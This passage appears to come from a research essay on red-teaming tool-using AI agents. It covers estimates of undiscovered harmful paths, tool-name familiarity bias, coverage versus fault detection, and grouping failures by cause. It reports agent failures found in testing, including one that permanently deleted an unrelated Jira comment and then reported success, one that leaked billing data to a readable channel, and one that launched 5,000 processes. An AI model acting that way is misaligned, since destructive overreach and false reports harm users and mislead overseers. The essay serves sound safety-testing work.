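The search was far from finished after 250 scenarios. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the 49 harmful scenarios followed 48 different planned paths, so 47 paths appeared once and one appeared twice. The Chao1 estimate of the total is

48 + 47² ÷ (2 × 1) ≈ 1,150

The correction in Böhme's full version lowers this to about 1,130. The Good–Turing estimate gives a 96% chance (47/49) that the next harmful scenario would follow a new path. For GLM-5.2, all 79 harmful scenarios followed different paths.

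The figure of 1,100 or more shows that many paths remain to be found, but it isn't a reliable count. If one more of the 49 scenarios had repeated an earlier path, the estimate would have been about 550. Böhme mentions a rule of thumb that forecasts should extend no further than twice the sampling effort, but finding 1,100 paths would take at least 22 times as many harmful scenarios as the study found.

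There may also be far fewer weaknesses than paths, because X-AgentRed's variations on a harmful path can expose the same mistake. The 48 paths for GPT-5.6 Sol ended in only 17 different tools.

### An experiment that would isolate familiarity

Jung and colleagues did not measure how familiar the generator was with the tools. The services in their experiment are well-known products, such as Gmail, Slack and Stripe, or everyday functions, such as a calendar and a clock. The experiment therefore doesn't include new services, where they expect the bias to be worst. STAC's narrow coverage could be due to familiarity, its short chains or its prompt.

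As with the dependency graph, a tester could isolate the effect of familiarity by renaming the services and leaving everything else the same. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, did this with block-stacking puzzles, renaming the terms for the blocks' positions without changing the rules or the shortest solutions. A language model produced valid plans for 67.5% of the puzzles with the original terms, but only 40.0% when all the terms were new. The model never refused to try, so the new names alone caused the drop.

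For test generation, the same generator would write one set of scenarios for services with their real names and another for the same services with invented names. The prompt, path length and number of scenarios would stay fixed, and the order of the tools would change at random. If Slack appeared in 10% of the planned paths under its own name but 5% under an invented one, the name would explain the difference. If its share stayed the same, the generator would be choosing it for some other reason, such as its usefulness for leaks. Renaming half the services, then the other half instead, would show whether the generator shifts toward those that keep their real names.

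The new names should still describe what the tools do, but in different words. A generator might avoid tools with meaningless names only because it can't tell what they do. When *Live API-Bench* (2025) replaced function names with numbers, agents did slightly worse on one set of tasks and failed severely on two others. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) gives rules for choosing names that are descriptive but worded differently. Its new name for a currency tool, for example, avoids both "currency" and "rate". It also renames the tools' inputs, which could otherwise reveal the service.

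Testers should also try more than one naming scheme. *Lomekwi* (Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu, 2026) compared nonsense words, random strings and single letters as names in a puzzle game, and found that the choice affected how often Claude Opus solved it. Blankenstein and colleagues instead shuffled the existing names among interchangeable tools. A tester could similarly swap the names of a famous chat service and an invented one to see whether the generator relies on the name or the functions.

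A strong model may recognize a service even without its name. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) replaced every name in 360 planning problems with random strings. GPT-5 solved 152, down from 205, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231, down from 245. Gemini's written reasoning showed that it often recognized four of the eight kinds of problem from their structure. A chat service with channels, threads and emoji reactions would be just as easy to recognize. The tester could ask the generator afterward which real product each service resembles, and analyze the recognized services separately. Invented services would be harder to recognize, but they would also change the structure that the experiment is meant to hold fixed.

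The tester should count planned paths before discarding invalid scenarios. *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (2024) found that two small models wrote valid calls only 12% and 25% of the time for functions that were rare in training data. More than half of their failures were calls to functions that don't exist. If a generator tried renamed tools as often as the originals but made more mistakes with them, counting only valid scenarios would make it seem to have avoided them.

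This part of the experiment would take fairly few resources because it needs no target, simulator or judge. With 250 scenarios in each set, a drop from 10% to 5% in one tool's share would be just large enough to distinguish from chance. Pairs of tools need much larger samples because each pair is rarer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% in a pair's share, a tester would need about 4,700 scenarios in each set.

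With an open model, testers could also measure familiarity directly. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) counted how often terms appeared together in the batches of text used to train OLMo models. *Counting Clues* (2025) instead used Infini-gram, a search index of open training collections, to count terms that appear within 1,000 tokens of each other. A tester could use an OLMo model as the generator and check whether service pairs common in its training data are also common in its scenarios. The counts would need cleaning, since "slack", "drive" and "stripe" are also ordinary words. The counts alone couldn't establish why a pair is common in the scenarios, because people write about services together when the services work well together, which is also a good reason to test them together.

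Finding that names matter would not show whether the bias hides failures. To find out, the tester could plant the same weakness in the real and renamed versions of a pair of services and compare how many scenarios the generator needs to expose it in each.

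## Whether wider coverage finds more failures

Testing more combinations of tools can reveal failures in combinations that would otherwise go untested. But it may not find more failures overall, because testers have limited budgets and each test of a new combination replaces another test that might have been more likely to expose a failure.

### When broader tests find more faults

In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj divides coverage into five parts, such as the share of tools called. The paper's formal proposition is that if one set of tests scores at least as high as another on all five parts, it should find at least as many distinct faults on average, "under mild regularity conditions on the fault distribution". The proposition doesn't specify those conditions.

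A broader set of tests finds at least as many failures as a narrower one if it includes every test in the narrower set, because adding tests doesn't remove failures already found. If the two sets contain different tests, the broader one can find fewer. Suppose only one of an agent's six tools has a fault. Tests that call four of the working tools would miss it, while tests that call only the faulty tool and the remaining working one could find it. The broader set does better on average if every tool is equally likely to have a fault and both sets test the tools they cover equally well, but either assumption may be false.

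Bhardwaj says that an experiment confirms the proposition, but the experiment only recorded token counts, cost and response time over 5,250 runs with five models, and checked that the software had logged every run. It didn't compare sets of tests with different coverage or count the faults they found. In a later experiment the agents passed every check, so there were no failed tasks to detect. Experiments with deliberately worsened agents were still in preparation.

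### Breadth against yield

In Jung and colleagues' comparison, TRACE covered more tools than STAC on every target but caused harm only about a quarter as often overall. Its tests were probably worse at exposing failures, since each planned path had only two tools and there were no follow-up messages.

The number of failures found also depends on the target model. X-AgentRed covered about 37% of the tools on both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, but caused harm more than twice as often with DeepSeek. STAC had its widest coverage on Claude Opus 4.8, where it found the fewest failures. Testing longer paths didn't reliably find more harm either. Jung and colleagues suggest that extra steps may give safety checks more chances to intervene.

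A simple model shows when breadth is worth its cost. Let h be the chance that a combination has a weakness, and e the chance that one test of that combination exposes it. If a tester tries k combinations n times each,

expected weaknesses found = k × h × (1 − (1 − e)ⁿ)

With 250 tests and e = 10%, this gives:

| How the tester uses 250 tests | Chance of a weakness (h) | Expected weaknesses found |
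|---|---|---|
| 250 combinations, once each | 10% | 2.5 |
| 25 combinations, ten times each | 10% | 1.6 |
| 25 combinations, ten times each | 20% | 3.3 |

Whether wider coverage finds more failures depends on how well the tester can predict where they are. If all tool combinations are equally risky, spreading the tests across many combinations finds more failures, because repeated tests of one combination often expose the same weakness. Concentrating the tests on a few combinations finds more if the tester can pick ones that are twice as likely to have a weakness.

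X-AgentRed's results could help predict this, since its variations on harmful paths caused harm more often than new random walks did (27.7% compared with 18.0%). Variations therefore suit a tester who wants as many harmful scenarios as possible. But if the tester counts distinct mistakes, and every harmful scenario from a new walk exposes a different one, variations are better only if more than 65% of their harmful scenarios expose new mistakes (18.0 ÷ 27.7). The share could easily be lower, since variations keep the steps that caused the harm. Variations also need a harmful path to start from, and the first one has to come from a new search.

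### The dispute over code coverage

Bhardwaj compares the proposition that wider coverage finds more failures to a "well-established" link between code coverage and fault detection in conventional software, but researchers have disagreed about that link for years. According to *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (2016), Wong and colleagues found that fault detection was more closely related to coverage than to the number of tests. But after studying Java programs, Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded in 2014 that "high levels of coverage do not indicate that a test suite is effective."

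A larger set of tests usually runs more code and finds more faults, so coverage and fault detection can rise together even if coverage itself contributes nothing. Inozemtseva and Holmes compared sets with the same number of tests and found only a low to moderate correlation between the two, as *Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries* (2021) reports. They used artificial faults, but studies of real bugs haven't settled the question. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) describes a study of two large systems in which coverage correlated moderately with test effectiveness in one and strongly in the other. It also describes a comparison of whole projects that found no significant correlation between coverage and the number of bugs after release.

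*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) revisits the question for tests written by language models. Eleven models wrote about 100,000 tests for 318 methods (small units of code) from 17 Java projects. Each method had a known bug, and the models saw either the buggy version or the corrected one.

When the models were given correct code, coverage helped predict which models' tests would catch bugs introduced later, even among test sets of the same size. When they were given buggy code, coverage no longer reliably predicted whether their tests would find the bug. One likely reason is that a model can treat the faulty behavior as intended and write a test that runs the faulty line and passes.

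Testing agents for safety is more like testing the buggy code, because the tester is looking for failures the agent already has. A judge that fails to detect a leak also approves a faulty result, no matter how many tools the test covered.

Coverage has had similar problems in tests of neural networks. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's internal units that the tests activate. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, cites an evaluation in which raising neuron coverage did not necessarily help find defects. Calling a tool is more meaningful than activating a neuron, but a tester can still raise tool coverage with calls unrelated to any harm.

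Agent testers could control for test-suite size with logs they already have. They could draw many random sets of 50 runs of similar length from one method's 250 runs on one target. If the sets with higher pair coverage also exposed more distinct mistakes, the difference couldn't come from the number of tests, the generator or the target.

### How many factors a failure involves

Research on conventional software suggests that testers may not need to try every long path. Qin and colleagues report that Kuhn and colleagues began studying fault reports in the early 2000s and found that failures typically involved only one or two settings and rarely as many as six. Testing every pair of settings could therefore detect most faults. If agents fail in the same way, a tester could expose most failures by covering small groups of tools, regardless of the longer paths they appear in.

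Qin and colleagues also measured how well coverage of such groups predicts fault detection. They built 295,624 sets of 2 to 50 tests for eight programs, including the Linux kernel, under 32 conditions. Three-way coverage was the most useful version of this measure. Pair coverage often reached 100%, so it couldn't distinguish between sets, and larger groups were so numerous that even good sets covered few of them.

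On average, three-way coverage accounted for 59% of the variation in the number of faults found, but the figure ranged from 0% to about 95%, depending on the program and the settings included. A measure of test similarity accounted for only 3% of the variation in randomly built test sets.

The 59% probably overstates the effect of coverage. The test sets contained 2 to 50 tests, so their size could explain part of the relationship. For three of the programs, the researchers also counted a fault as found whenever a test included a combination known to trigger it, but an agent test can include a dangerous pair of tools without causing any harm.

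In *TESTIFAI*, Arif, Botoeva and colleagues (2026) found some support for the few-factor idea in models that classify images and text. They changed the inputs in several ways at once, for example by blurring and brightening an image. A predictor trained only on tests with one or two changes could estimate a model's accuracy under three or four changes with an error below 7% over groups of tests, and this required 60% to 80% fewer model runs. But the method predicts average accuracy, which a rare failure barely affects.

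Wan and Wang show that a low average failure rate can conceal failures on many questions. They gave four models 1,500 questions about images and altered the images, the wording of the questions, or both. Each question had 20 wordings and its image had 20 versions, which made 400 combinations. Two Qwen models failed 29% and 26% of the questions they had answered correctly under every separate change when tested on the combinations, counting a question as failed if they got at least one combination wrong. Yet they failed fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests of these questions. When the researchers reran the failed tests, about 90% failed again, so chance explains little of the result.

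Untested combinations can therefore hide many failures. But covering pairs evenly was not the most efficient way to find them. The next table gives the share of these vulnerable questions that each method found with 25 combined tests per question:

| Which combinations came first | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 43% | 44% |
| A covering array of pairs | 53% | 57% |
| The strongest changes | 65% | 68% |
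| Those that failed most often in other models | 80% | 80% |

The covering array included every pair of values for four factors: the type and strength of the image change, and the type and strength of the text change. It did better than random choice but worse than methods that used information about where failures were likely.

Agent testers can't easily copy the most successful method, which relied on a record of past failures. Wan and Wang had the other models' results for all 400 combinations, but a record of past agent failures leaves out the combinations that earlier generators never tried.

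It is also unclear how many factors an agent failure usually involves. X-AgentRed's harmful paths had a median planned length of eight or nine steps, depending on the target, but some of those steps may not have been necessary for the harm. A tester could find out by removing one step at a time and rerunning the scenario until the harm disappears. A failure can also depend on factors other than tools. The billing leak might require only two tool calls, but it also requires a channel that outsiders can read. Tests that cover every pair of tools could miss this failure if they all use a private channel.

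### Weighing combinations by use and severity

A generator that favors familiar combinations may be testing what users do most often. If so, some of its bias could be useful, because a failure in a common task affects more people. To compare combinations, a tester can estimate the harm each one would cause:

expected harm = frequency × failure probability × severity

Frequency is how often users run the combination, and severity is the average cost of a failure. This example uses invented figures for one month:

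| Combination | Runs | Failure probability | Cost per failure | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a contact, send an email | 100,000 | 0.1% | $100 | $10,000 |
| Find a company car, unlock it | 100 | 1% | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Look up a route, create a calendar event | 100 | 1% | $50 | $50 |

The car combination is a thousand times rarer than the email one, but its expected harm is five times as high because a failure could lead to a stolen car. The route combination is as rare as the car combination and fails as often, but it matters far less than the email combination because a wrong calendar entry is easy to fix. So rarity alone is a poor reason to test a combination or to ignore it.

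Rare combinations can still matter when there are many of them. A thousand combinations like the route and calendar one would together cause as much expected harm as the car combination. But the tester would have to test all thousand, whereas fixing the one car failure would prevent the same amount of harm.

The chance of finding a failure also affects where tests are most useful. If a test fails as often as real use does, 250 tests of the car combination have a 92% chance of exposing the failure, while 250 tests of the email combination have a 22% chance. Testers usually design situations to be difficult, so their chances could be higher.

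Conventional software testing already uses frequency this way. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* describes Productive Coverage, a method by Ivankovic and colleagues that directs developers to untested code that resembles well-tested code or runs often in production. Developers responded positively, and the quality of their tests improved. An agent's developer could similarly count tool combinations in records of real use.

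A new service has no usage records, and a combination that is rare in training data may be common in use. For example, a company's agents might constantly combine two internal services that no public text mentions. How often a language model generates a combination is therefore a poor substitute for data on what users do. Even usage data can't show how often people will use a combination that has only just become possible.

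Severity needs separate attention because a good average can hide a rare but serious failure. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose that banks test agents on both routine tasks and situations likely to cause failures, with more runs where mistakes would do more harm. The resulting reports would list the frequency and severity of errors and identify gaps in coverage. An agent that failed a minimum safety requirement couldn't pass, however well it performed on average. The proposal is a draft, and Hsu and colleagues don't test whether it finds more failures than other approaches.

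### Distinct paths and distinct failures

X-AgentRed's 192 harmful scenarios followed 190 distinct planned paths, with paths counted separately for each target. Jung and colleagues caution that such figures show "structural diversity, not distinct causal failure mechanisms".

The last tool in each path gives a rough idea of the overlap. For GLM-5.2, 79 paths ended in 19 different tools, and for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 44 paths ended in 14. But the last tool doesn't identify the mistake, since an agent can use the same messaging tool to leak private data or to spread false information.

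Individual cases show more clearly how mistakes differ. In the billing case, the agent overlooked who could read the channel. In one of STAC's scenarios, a user asked the agent to start a scheduled batch job by hand because a file was missing. The agent launched 5,000 processes on a machine with two virtual processors, and the machine ran out of resources. In one of TRACE's scenarios, the agent had to delete a test object but couldn't find it. It permanently deleted an unrelated comment from a live Jira issue and reported that it had done what the user asked. TRACE found the fewest failures of the three methods, but this one would be worth fixing.

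Sorting failures by type of harm doesn't solve the problem. In 11 of X-AgentRed's 192 harmful scenarios, both judges found harm but didn't agree on any category. The categories also describe consequences rather than causes. For example, data can leak because an agent ignored who was in a channel or because it confused two people with the same name.

A better way to group failures is to fix one mistake and see which failures disappear. For example, a developer could instruct the agent to check who can read a channel or document before posting to it, then rerun all the harmful scenarios several times. The failures that stopped would probably share a cause. The fix would have to be narrow, because an instruction to ask the user before every action might stop nearly all the failures and make them look like one mistake. Yun and colleagues did something similar with chatbots when they trained a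 target chatbot on one method's tests and then tried the other method's tests on it.

Counting causes instead of paths can change how productive a search appears. Wan and Wang found that Qwen2.5-VL failed 1,111 combined tests on questions where it had passed every separate test, but these failures came from only 155 questions. They therefore counted each question once when comparing testing methods.

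If many failing paths share one cause, a tester may need only a few of them to find it. Wide coverage is still useful after the fix, because an agent that has learned to check who can read a Slack channel may not do the same for Telegram or a shared document.
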